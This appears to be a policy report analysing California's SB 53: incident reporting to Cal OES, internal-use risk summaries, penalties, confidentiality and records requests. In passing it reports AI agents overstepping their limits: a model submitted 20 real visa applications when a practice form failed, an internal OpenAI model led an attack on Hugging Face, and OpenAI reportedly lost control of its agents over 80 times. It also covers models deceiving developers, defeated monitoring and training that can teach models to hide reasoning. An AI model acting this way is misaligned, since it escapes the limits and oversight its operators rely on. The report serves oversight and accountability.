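Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced agents.

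The three agencies' guidance is broader than SB 53. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so undermines either the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. Nobody has to be hurt or deceived. Hoefer thinks the definition fits the case of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. SB 53 would not require a report of that unless the model had also deceived Anthropic in a way that met the rest of SB 53's own definition.

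The guidance also covers near-misses and asks developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause and prepare an after-action report. These records would answer most of the questions the specimen leaves open.

Even so, Cal OES might struggle to call the guidance equivalent to SB 53. The guidance concentrates on training and evaluation, while SB 53 also covers models in everyday use. The guidance also excludes cases in which an adversary's instructions are the primary cause, so if a thief used stolen model weights to injure someone, it probably wouldn't count as a control incident. Cal OES can designate more than one federal document, so others might cover what this one leaves out.

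Outside assessors could learn less under such an arrangement even if the federal rule were stricter. The federal government would receive better reports, but California might receive none from the companies that switched, and Cal OES's annual report can cover only incidents the agency has reviewed.

### Penalties for not reporting

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as required faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, under Business and Professions Code section 22757.15. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, so Cal OES cannot fine anyone, and a company hacked by an AI agent cannot use this section to sue the agent's developer.

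The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold has the same duty to report as OpenAI but faces no fine under the section for ignoring it. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit than about the fine.

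Enforcement is also difficult because incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell when one is missing. They can spot gaps in the documents that SB 53 makes public. In September 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without risk assessments that it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could compare OpenAI's commitments with what the company had published.

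The Attorney General would usually depend on a whistleblower, a victim or a journalist to reveal an unreported incident. The other likely source is the developer, which might publish an account of the incident without having reported it. Companies that disclose voluntarily are therefore at greater risk of a penalty than those that keep quiet.

### How many reports Cal OES has received

The number of reports filed in 2026 is not public, and Snow did not give it at the August hearing.

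Earlier in the hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told witnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Neither witness addressed this, but John Lindsay of OpenAI offered to follow up on policy questions once the company finished its investigation.

Her remark is weaker evidence than it sounds. She was speaking about the whole act and had just said that no company met its thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she may have meant the amount of computing that brings a developer under the law. If so, the doubt was out of date by August. Anthropic said that one of the models in its incidents was not a frontier model, which implies that the others were.

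In his opening statement, Snow acknowledged that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had come to light through voluntary public disclosure, without any legal obligation to report them. He said the cybersecurity center briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 only after those incidents, and that it had more meetings scheduled. Developers may have filed reports about other events unknown to the public, or the portal may have received no reports.

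## Filing summaries of risks from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, even when no incident has occurred. A good summary could warn of a danger before it causes an incident, and could cover models that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Why assessors want to know about internal use

A company's own staff usually get its strongest models first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how long this head start lasts. For GPT-4 it was about six months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws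 by itself. The head start may be shrinking for some models. METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, although OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

Safeguards are sometimes weaker inside the company. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the safety filters in the customer version. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial. Internal models may also have access to the code, computers and data that a company uses to train and test its next models. Delaney and colleagues worry that a misbehaving model, or an employee misusing one, could corrupt that work in ways that are hard to detect and carry over into later models. The research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was a model that OpenAI used only internally.

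The 2025 International AI Safety Report found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Information about internal use would also help outside assessors judge how much AI is speeding up AI development. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview. If every large developer reported a figure like that each quarter, forecasters would have much better evidence.

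### What a summary must contain

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates to the agency in writing.

The sentence does not require an assessment, so a company that has made none arguably has nothing to summarise. But the word "any" is broad, and the act does not say who must have made the assessment. If a company's security team and an outside evaluator both assessed the same model for catastrophic risk, the natural reading is that Cal OES should receive a summary of both.

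The act does not list what a summary must contain, as Charnock and colleagues point out. For transparency reports on released models, the California Legislature also asked for the results and the role of outside evaluators. For internal use it mentioned only the assessment. The Cal OES page on the act quotes the sentence without adding any guidance. A company could therefore try sending something like this invented example:

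> During the quarter, we assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of our frontier models under our published framework. We concluded that our safeguards keep this risk at an acceptable level. We will continue to monitor it.

The Attorney General might argue that this text mentions an assessment without summarising it. But the act does not specify how much more the company would have to disclose. An official could not learn from this text which models the company uses, what it lets them do unsupervised, or what evidence supports the word "acceptable".

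SB 53 does limit what a company can write, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, even in unpublished documents. A company that knew its monitoring had failed but called it effective would probably break the law. However, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and vague statements are seldom false.

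The act also does not define "internal use". Researchers often limit similar terms to systems available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues also include models that customers can use, if the developer relies on them for sensitive work such as generating training data or running safety tests. SB 53 supports the wider meaning, since it covers internal use of the developer's "frontier models" and makes no exception for those already on sale. A company that took the narrower view could leave a released model out of its summaries even if that model does much of its research.

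The developer also largely controls the timing. Even with quarterly filing, a six-week period of internal use like Mythos Preview's could start and end between two summaries. If the timing were random, the period would include a filing date a little less than half the time. The next summary should still cover the model if the developer had assessed it, but by then the public would already know the model existed. A developer may also choose a longer interval. The act sets no maximum, does not explain what makes a schedule reasonable, and gives Cal OES no express power to reject one.

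Researchers have suggested ways to make these reports fuller. Delaney and colleagues want each developer to argue, with evidence, that its internal use is acceptably safe. The developer would consider whether a model or a rogue employee has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm. Charnock and colleagues propose a set of questions. Their priorities include how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

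| | SB 53 | Delaney and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to report | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Within 14 days if a change undermines the previous safety argument; otherwise every three months | After a significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |
| What to report | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Evidence on means, motive and opportunity, with counterarguments and reasons for omissions | Capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance |
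| Who would see it | Cal OES | The regulator in full; the public in a summary that leaves out defences against insiders | The public in outline; regulators and trusted outsiders in detail |

Either proposal would take more work than SB 53 requires. Some of the tests are hard to run reliably, and Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much staff and time the proposals would need. They expect most of the work to come at the start, because large developers already produce much of the material when they release a model. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so they should already have some of the information in writing.

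### Whether the law encourages thin assessments

Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty of this kind can backfire. If a company has to report only the risk assessments it makes, and no rule sets a standard for their quality, it has a reason to make fewer of them or to make them less thorough. A careful company would have more to report to the state than a careless one, and some of it would be embarrassing.

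The framework that SB 53 requires every large developer to publish partly addresses this objection. The developer must describe in it how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must then comply with its framework. If it promised to assess every new model before wide internal use and then skipped one, it would violate the act, even though the sentence about summaries does not require an assessment.

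This makes it risky to skip assessments altogether, but it does little to prevent superficial ones. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. If a company commits only to a "risk review", it might comply by holding a meeting. Committing to specific tests means it can be sued for leaving one out, so lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. A company can also weaken a demanding framework, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

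Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. They acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. One reason is that the frameworks create a written record, which regulators and others can use if a company's safety claims turn out to be wrong.

That reasoning works better for documents that outsiders can read, such as those the Midas Project checked at OpenAI. A watchdog can read the framework's commitment on internal use, but not the summary that might show whether the company kept it.

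Even an honest assessment can miss a lot. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation like Rein's.

### Who at Cal OES may read the summaries

SB 53 requires Cal OES to protect "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" from unauthorised access and to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know". These precautions are sensible because a summary might describe how a company monitors its models or guards their weights. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might also get hold of the information.

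It is unclear whether the need-to-know rule also covers incident reports. The incident form includes a question about whether the event was associated with internal use, and a report with a "yes" answer could count as one "related to internal use". The wording gives this reading some support, because the paragraph just before the rule refers to "summaries", and the California Legislature could have repeated that word if it had meant only summaries.

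But the rule is better read as covering only the summaries. The two paragraphs form a single subdivision, which otherwise deals only with internal-use assessments, and the rules for incident reports are in other subdivisions. The act's official digest also uses "report" for the assessments submitted to the state (and misprints "internal use" as "internet use"), so the change of word probably means little.

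The wider reading would matter most for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Fewer officials could read reports of such incidents and look for patterns among them, although anyone who needed the reports for a review would still have access. Under either reading, the summaries have a narrower audience than the incident reports, because the act leaves the summaries out of both the annual report and the list of documents that the state may pass on.

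### How the assessments stopped being public

For most of the summer of 2025, SB 53 would have made internal-use assessments public. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes the version of 8 July. That version required large developers to post "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" on their websites, though they could redact sensitive material if they described what they removed. It also required them to publish a safety protocol that gave their reporting schedule, "specified in days", and described "in specific detail" how they would test for risks from internal use.

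The committee then added a requirement that, from 2030, an independent auditor check every year whether a large developer had followed its own protocol. The committee chose the late date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

Both requirements were still in the bill on 20 August, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Auditors would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary of each audit. The Attorney General's annual report would have included anonymized and aggregated information from those summaries, giving outsiders some independent evidence about whether companies were following their protocols.

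Legislators removed both requirements within the next three weeks. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, lists only two further amendments, on 2 and 5 September. Legislators had probably removed the audits by 2 September, because the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of that day's text, repeats much of the committee's July list of additions but leaves out the audits.

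It is less clear which amendment ended publication of the internal-use assessments. The final wording, which provides for confidential summaries to Cal OES, was in place by 5 September. According to the California Legislature's analysis of that day's text, incident reports would now go to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General.

The only reason on record is in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second hearing on 11 September, which listed both removals among changes made "to address opposition concerns" without explaining either one separately. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had complained that detailed transparency reports could make companies lose their competitive edge and reveal weaknesses to attackers. The same argument applies at least as strongly to unreleased models, but it is not evidence of who asked for this particular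 change.

There was little time to debate it. The committee noted that the amendments had gone into print late the previous week and that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill the next day, and the Senate agreed to the amendments on 13 September. The committee wrote in its analysis that the summaries were "particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". That is as good a reason to inform the public as it is to inform the state early.

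At least one change made the bill stricter for companies. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols, and by September the bill also required developers to comply with those protocols. The July text had the same weakness as the final law, because it covered only the assessments a company chose to make. But publication would have let outsiders see which companies had assessed their internal use carefully and which had barely done so.

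### What companies disclose voluntarily

Cal OES must keep the summaries confidential, but SB 53 does not prevent a company from publishing its own. Anthropic has published several similar documents, including a general risk report in February 2026 and a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. It shared internal materials with METR for one of its sabotage reports and answered METR's questions.

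These documents can contain admissions that SB 53 does not clearly require. In a risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally trained against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such training can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, and Anthropic was unsure how much this had affected the final model. An assessor who relies on a model's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions would want to know about the error, but a company could easily leave it out of a short summary to Cal OES.

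The companies' published frameworks address internal use in different ways. Delaney and colleagues cite three of them:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its February 2026 version, covers the risk that AI systems sabotage the company from inside.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives examples of safeguards for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might undermine human control.
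- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that can withstand both malicious insiders and misaligned models.

None of these passages gives a schedule for filing summaries with California. The final act lets a company disclose its own schedule only to Cal OES, whereas the July draft would have put that schedule in a public document.

Some commitments also apply only at a high level of danger. In a survey answer printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI wrote that models with "Critical" capability, the top level in its framework, would need additional safeguards during development whether or not it released them. It also wrote that it had no such models. The commitment therefore did not yet require additional safeguards for any model its staff were using.

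A voluntary commitment can replace some of what the Legislature dropped, at least for a while. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. Anthropic retreated from earlier commitments to pause development in the same policy revision, and the index urges it to reverse that change. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework only until the company changes it.

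METR has obtained more direct evidence by asking companies for access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for a 2026 risk report, the first to assess internal use across several companies. xAI did not take part. METR could study the models directly, whereas SB 53 gives Cal OES no express right to look beyond the summaries it receives. But METR needed each company's consent, and any of the four could refuse access for a later report.

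Companies could publish more with little extra work. Charnock and colleagues suggest releasing redacted versions of the summaries that companies already write for California, and for New York under its similar law. Delaney and colleagues would keep details of a company's defences against its own employees in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could use them as a guide. They consider evidence about misbehaving models, which outside assessors need most, more suitable for a public summary.

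## Asking the state for the reports

A researcher who wants to read an incident report or an internal-use summary can ask Cal OES for it, look for a copy that the state has given to someone else, or ask the company that wrote it. Cal OES will almost certainly refuse. But it also holds related records that SB 53 does not make confidential, and it might have to release some of those.

### How a records request normally works

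The California constitution gives the public a right to see government records and requires courts to interpret limits on that right narrowly. According to the California Legislature's *AB-370 California Public Records Act* (2025), state and local agencies must make their records available for inspection unless an exception applies. Anyone may request records without giving a reason.

The agency has 10 days to decide whether it holds records that it must release, and to explain its decision. It must also estimate when it will provide them, according to *AB 370* (2025), a briefing for public agencies by the law firm LCW. In unusual circumstances, the agency can take up to 14 more days to decide. A 2025 amendment added cyberattacks to those circumstances, so an attack that locked Cal OES out of its files could delay a request. These deadlines apply only to the decision, and the documents can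 take months to arrive.

An agency that refuses a request must show either that a specific exemption covers the record, as one does for many police investigation files, or that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure in that particular case. The agency has the burden of proof in this balancing test, so a close case should go to the requester. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest when it can reasonably separate the two. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the judge may read the record in private. If the agency loses, it pays the requester's legal fees.

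Cal OES's *Public Records Act Request* page asks for requests that are specific and focused. Reading records at its offices is free, but copies cost money. The page also warns that the agency may delay its response while it decides whether an exemption applies, although statutory deadlines limit that delay.

### What SB 53 exempts

SB 53 fully exempts three kinds of report from the Public Records Act: incident reports submitted to Cal OES, reports on risks from internal use, and employee reports. The balancing test therefore does not apply. Cal OES can withhold a report without showing that its release would harm anyone, and it does not have to release a redacted version. The exemption applies whatever a report contains, so it covers one with only a date and a vague sentence as well as one that explains how to defeat a company's monitoring.

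The California constitution requires the Legislature to justify keeping these documents secret. The Legislature did so for all three kinds in one sentence, on the grounds that publishing them might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. It did not cite trade secrets, although it protected them elsewhere in the act. It also did not cite protecting employees from retaliation, which is the most obvious reason to keep their reports secret.

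The sentence also justifies less secrecy than the act provides. Publicity can hamper the response to an incident only while the response continues, but the exemption has no end date. A requester could argue in court that the Legislature never showed a need to withhold harmless details forever, but a judge would probably hesitate to override such an explicit exemption on that ground.

The exemption covers incident reports submitted to Cal OES, but not an emergency disclosure that a developer makes to the police under the 24-hour rule. The police could usually withhold their investigation file under the ordinary exemption, but California law generally requires them to release the time and substance of requests for assistance, unless doing so would endanger someone or the investigation. A researcher might therefore learn more about the most urgent incidents from a police log than from Cal OES.

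Members of the public can also publish reports they filed themselves. The agency's copies are exempt from public records requests, but SB 53 does not require the people who wrote the reports to keep them confidential.

### Records about the reports

Cal OES must have many records that are neither incident reports nor summaries. The ordinary rules apply to those, and some would be quite informative:

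| Record | What it could show | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports filed each month | Whether developers are reporting anything | A very small number might identify a company |
| Blank forms and filing instructions | Whether Cal OES asks for more than the statute requires | Few, unless they reveal how to attack the portal |
| Guidance and slides for developers | How Cal OES interprets terms such as "deceptive techniques" | Drafts and legal advice may be exempt |
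| Job descriptions and staffing plans | How many people review reports, and what they know about AI | Few for posts and pay; more for security arrangements |
| Letters setting a schedule for internal-use summaries | Which companies file, and how often | A company may call the letter part of its confidential filing |
| Correspondence about the Hugging Face incident | Why Cal OES decided that no report was due | Legal advice, cybersecurity or an active investigation |

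The blank incident form should be the easiest record to get, since any member of the public can use the portal to report an incident. Cal OES should also find it hard to withhold guidance it has already given to companies. Jonathan Snow told the August hearing that the agency had briefed developers on their duties, and an agency cannot easily claim that slides it has shown to outsiders are private deliberation.

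A count of the reports is more difficult because the Public Records Act gives access to existing records and generally does not oblige an agency to write new ones. But if the portal can produce a total, Cal OES may have to extract it and can charge the requester for the work. The agency might object that a count of one, soon after a well-known incident, would reveal who had reported, but this objection would not apply to a count of zero. The agency would also have difficulty arguing that releasing a yearly total is dangerous, because SB 53 requires it to produce an annual report with aggregated information about incidents.

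The letters in which large developers choose their own schedule for internal-use summaries might be the most useful documents on the list. If a developer writes only "we will file every January", the letter contains no risk assessment, so it doesn't seem to be a report of one. An outside assessor could learn from it that the state receives information about that company's internal use only once a year. Cal OES could release the interval and black out anything sensitive.

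SB 53's exemption may not cover the correspondence about Hugging Face. Snow said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. If OpenAI never filed one, there is no incident report for SB 53 to exempt, and Cal OES would need another reason to withhold its exchanges with the company. It would probably have several. Legal advice is privileged, and the balancing test could protect details of weaknesses that OpenAI had not yet fixed. An older exemption also covers information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to Cal OES, including the companies' names. None of these would obviously protect a plain statement of which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

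A workable request might read:

> Please provide records from 1 January 2026 onwards that are sufficient to show (1) how many critical safety incident reports Cal OES received each month, with separate figures for developers and members of the public; (2) the filing interval in each letter that sets a schedule for internal-use summaries; and (3) any guidance or presentation on SB 53 that Cal OES gave to a developer. I am not requesting the contents of any report or summary. If a record contains exempt material, please release the remainder.

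It may also be worth requesting the incident reports in a separate request. Cal OES would refuse to release them, but the wording of its refusal could show whether it has any, since it might reply either that it has no such records or that the records are exempt. A careful agency lawyer could avoid revealing this by replying that any such records would be exempt.

No 2026 request for SB 53 records, or court ruling on one, appears to have become public, so how Cal OES would respond is untested.

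### Copies that the state passes on

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send an incident report or employee report only to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sending one, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. It does not have to reach any particular conclusion, ask the developer's permission or tell the public that it has shared a report.

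The list leaves out researchers, other American states, and outside bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the United Nations' scientific panel. Other states have had to approach companies themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

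The list does not apply to internal-use summaries, even if the recipient would be the federal government. Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on that information.

SB 53 does not expressly forbid Cal OES from sending an incident report to a researcher, but it arguably does so by implication. It lists four recipients, and the list would serve little purpose if the agency could send reports to anyone. Courts often infer from such a list that the legislature meant to exclude everyone else. The agency must also weigh the risks even before sending a report to the governor, so the Legislature was probably concerned about sending one to a university.

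The opposite argument is that the Legislature wrote explicit prohibitions when it wanted them. For example, SB 53 bars trade secrets from the annual report. A separate law requires the state's cybersecurity center to write a plan for sharing information about AI threats, and provides that certain information "shall not be transmitted or shared" except with state employees and approved contractors. SB 53 contains no such sentence about incident reports. Exemptions from the Public Records Act also normally allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to.

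For complete incident reports, the list is probably best read as a limit. Even if a court disagreed, Cal OES would have a reason not to make an exception for one trusted researcher, because under California law an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally can't refuse it to others. But the list doesn't prevent officials from discussing incidents in general terms, as Snow did at the August hearing.

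For internal-use summaries the case for a ban is much stronger, since Cal OES must also restrict access to people who need to know.

Some researchers might get access to the reports through the University of California. Courts treat the university as a state agency for records requests, and it is represented in the cybersecurity center that handles SB 53 reports, alongside the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Cal OES could plausibly decide that one of the university's laboratories was an "appropriate" state agency to help analyse an incident. Cal OES could also hire outside experts, who would then be working for the agency and not count as members of the public. In either case, the researchers could read the evidence but would probably have to promise not to publish it, so other assessors would gain little.

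If a copy of a report reached the Legislature, it would fall under a separate open-records law for legislators, which exempts, among other things, most correspondence with individual members. But SB 53 does not require recipients to keep a report secret. A committee could question a company about it at a public hearing, and would probably learn more from the company than a researcher could from Cal OES.

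### Copies in Washington

California's exemption would not cover a copy of a report held by a federal agency, because it applies only to the California Public Records Act and a state legislature cannot add exemptions to the federal Freedom of Information Act. A researcher could therefore request the federal copy. The agency would normally have 20 working days to respond, although waits are often much longer.

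The agency could still refuse under the federal act's own exemptions. It could withhold a classified report, or one whose release would interfere with a law enforcement investigation. Most often it would probably rely on the exemption for confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. SB 53 provides something close to such an assurance.

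An older case is even more relevant. A private nuclear industry institute collected reports of safety problems at power plants and voluntarily shared them with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A public interest group requested copies, but in 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed the commission to withhold them because the institute did not customarily make them public. An AI company could make much the same argument about an incident report, though the argument would be weaker if the company had already described the incident on its blog.

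Federal agencies must also release the parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and they can generally withhold information only if they foresee that disclosure would cause harm. A requester might therefore obtain the date of an incident and a few words about it. The law gives a researcher a better claim to a federal agency's copy of a report than to California's original, but the researcher would have to guess that the copy existed and which agency had it. The federal act does not cover Congress or the president's immediate advisers, and agencies can sometimes refuse even to confirm that they hold a record.

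### Asking the company

SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own incident report in full on the day it files it. A researcher can ask the company for the report, or ask whether it filed one. A refusal would be legal but might be worth mentioning in an assessment. If the company answers, the act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk applies to what it tells the researcher as well as what it tells the state.

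Victims are another source of information about incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. A company that an AI agent has attacked often has its own logs and less reason to protect the developer. Victims cannot help with incidents that stay inside the developer's network, which include most cases of a model deceiving the people who built it.

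Employees know more but take a greater risk, because SB 53's new whistleblower protections do not cover an engineer who gives an incident report to a professor or a journalist.

Even a government with subpoena power can struggle to get answers. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

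Nevertheless, Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A records request probably could not have made this public. This is one side's account at the start of a lawsuit, and the complaint's opening pages do not explain what counted as a loss of control, so the cases could range from trivial to alarming. But the lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence than the reporting system does, because California court records are generally open unless a judge seals them.

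### Whether the reports should be confidential

Defenders of confidentiality mainly argue that it encourages candour, because companies write less when they expect plaintiffs and journalists to read their reports. Arnold and Llerena, who want much more disclosure, agree that companies need clear assurances about confidential information.

SB 53 exempts the reports from disclosure but requires little detail in them. A developer can comply by filling in four items, and it must do so whether or not the public will see them. The case for confidentiality is stronger for a company's later explanations, because Cal OES has no express power to demand details and depends on companies to answer its questions willingly. Yet the exemption does not clearly cover the emails and calls in which a company explains what happened, unless the company files the explanation as an amended report. The ordinary public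 records rules may be all that protects the most candid material.

Security is a more straightforward concern. A detailed report could help someone reproduce the behaviour and show an attacker which company has a weakness it has not fixed. The act already lets companies redact their frameworks and transparency reports to address this problem. The Legislature could have applied the same rule to incident reports, with a delay to give companies time to make repairs. The best objection is that redaction can fail, because officials may not recognise which detail matters and a skilled attacker can combine harmless-looking facts from several reports. This is a stronger reason to withhold technical descriptions than to withhold the fact that an incident occurred.

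The trade secret argument is weak for incident reports and fairly strong for internal-use summaries. A short statement that a model deceived its developer is embarrassing, but it will seldom help a competitor build a better model. A summary might reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the company uses it in research, which competitors would want to know. California law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, so the blanket exemption might seem unnecessary even for the summaries. Companies can reply that, without it, they would depend on a small state office to spot every secret and defend it in court, and that a mistake could not be undone.

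On the other side, Arnold and Llerena point to how much outsiders contributed in the first days after OpenAI's disclosure. Academics, sceptics and employees of rival laboratories asked how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the models had received and whether there had been earlier warnings. Most of them work outside government and would have had no part in a confidential review. Admittedly, they had a public account from OpenAI to work with, and an SB 53 report would have given them much less. But they would have known from even a bare notice that there was something to ask about.

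Confidentiality also makes it hard to check the state's own work. Singer and colleagues describe the law as relying on government bodies to verify what companies claim. If Cal OES misreads the definition of a critical safety incident, or accepts an uninformative report, outsiders can't check its decision against the report. Legislators can do some of this checking for the public, but only if Cal OES or the Attorney General sends them the reports, which the act does not require.

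Cal OES already handles reports of hazardous material spills differently. Its records page directs people who want them to a public database, which they can search without filing a request. The comparison is imperfect, because neighbours can often see or smell a chemical spill, and a report of one rarely helps anyone cause another. But an entry in a similar database for AI incidents could give the date, the company, the kind of incident and the number of people hurt while revealing little about how to attack a model.

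## Reading the annual report

Researchers who cannot get the incident reports will have to rely on a yearly report about them from Cal OES. The public should be able to read it, but SB 53 lets the agency put very little in it.

### What the report must contain

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the act in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires Cal OES to provide "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its last report. The act does not define either term. "Anonymized" presumably rules out naming the developer, and probably the model too, since a name like Claude would identify the developer to most people. "Aggregated" suggests totals instead of accounts of single events. But the act does not specify which totals, so Cal OES could arguably comply without giving even the number of incidents.

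Cal OES must leave out of the report any information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law forbids it to release. The list does not include information that would only embarrass a company. Because the act says "would" compromise, a remote possibility of harm should not be enough to justify an omission. Unlike a developer that redacts its published framework, Cal OES does not have to describe what it removed and why, so readers may be unable to tell whether the year was uneventful or the report was heavily edited.

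The report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. Because the review has no deadline, an incident that a developer reports in November could miss the next annual report and appear a year later. If officials decide that an event did not meet the definition, they can leave it out. The report can include incidents that only a member of the public reported, if Cal OES chose to review them.

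Cal OES has not announced a format. The Cal OES page where developers file their reports does not mention the annual report.

### Whether the public will see it

SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the annual report to the Legislature and the governor but doesn't mention publishing it. According to the California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 version of the bill directed the Attorney General to "publish" a yearly summary of all incident and whistleblower reports.

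The public should be able to read the report, because the act makes Cal OES submit it under a general law on reports to the Legislature. That law, published by Public.Law as *Government Code section 9795*, requires a state agency to post such a report on its website and include a download address and a telephone number for ordering a paper copy. The agency must also send legislators a summary of at most one page. Each house notes in its journal that it received the report.

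Section 9795 sets no deadline for posting, and Cal OES can be slow to update its website. On 23 August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page listed nothing for 2026. The California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) shows the Assembly had received a Cal OES report dated 3 July, about a grant programme called Listos California. The Assembly's clerk passed that report to the Committee on Emergency Management. If the AI report follows the same route, it will go to legislators who specialise in fires and floods, not to the privacy committee, which held the August hearing on AI incidents.

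A researcher should therefore also check the Legislature's records. Public.Law's *Government Code section 10242.5* requires the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office, to keep a public online list of reports that agencies must file, with each report's due date and filing date. The office does not have to supply copies. But SB 53 does not exempt the annual report from the Public Records Act, so anyone could request it from Cal OES.

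### When the first report is due

Cal OES must produce its report every year, beginning January 1, 2027. The same act requires the Department of Technology to make its recommendations on the law's definitions by that date.

Lawyers have read the Cal OES deadline in different ways. According to an article in the National Law Review, the agency will start publishing "by" 1 January 2027, whereas DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, wrote "starting in 2027". The Legislature's list supports the earlier date. Its entry for the Cal OES report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows a due date of 1 January 2027 and the same day each year after. But the entry for the Department of Technology, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows the same date, so the list does not distinguish between the two phrases.

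The better reading is that Cal OES's duty begins on 1 January 2027 and that the agency has until the end of that year to produce the first report. Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in one act. SB 53 uses both wordings in a single section, with "beginning" for the Attorney General's report and "on or before" for the Department of Technology's. A report due on 1 January would also have to cover a year that ended the day before.

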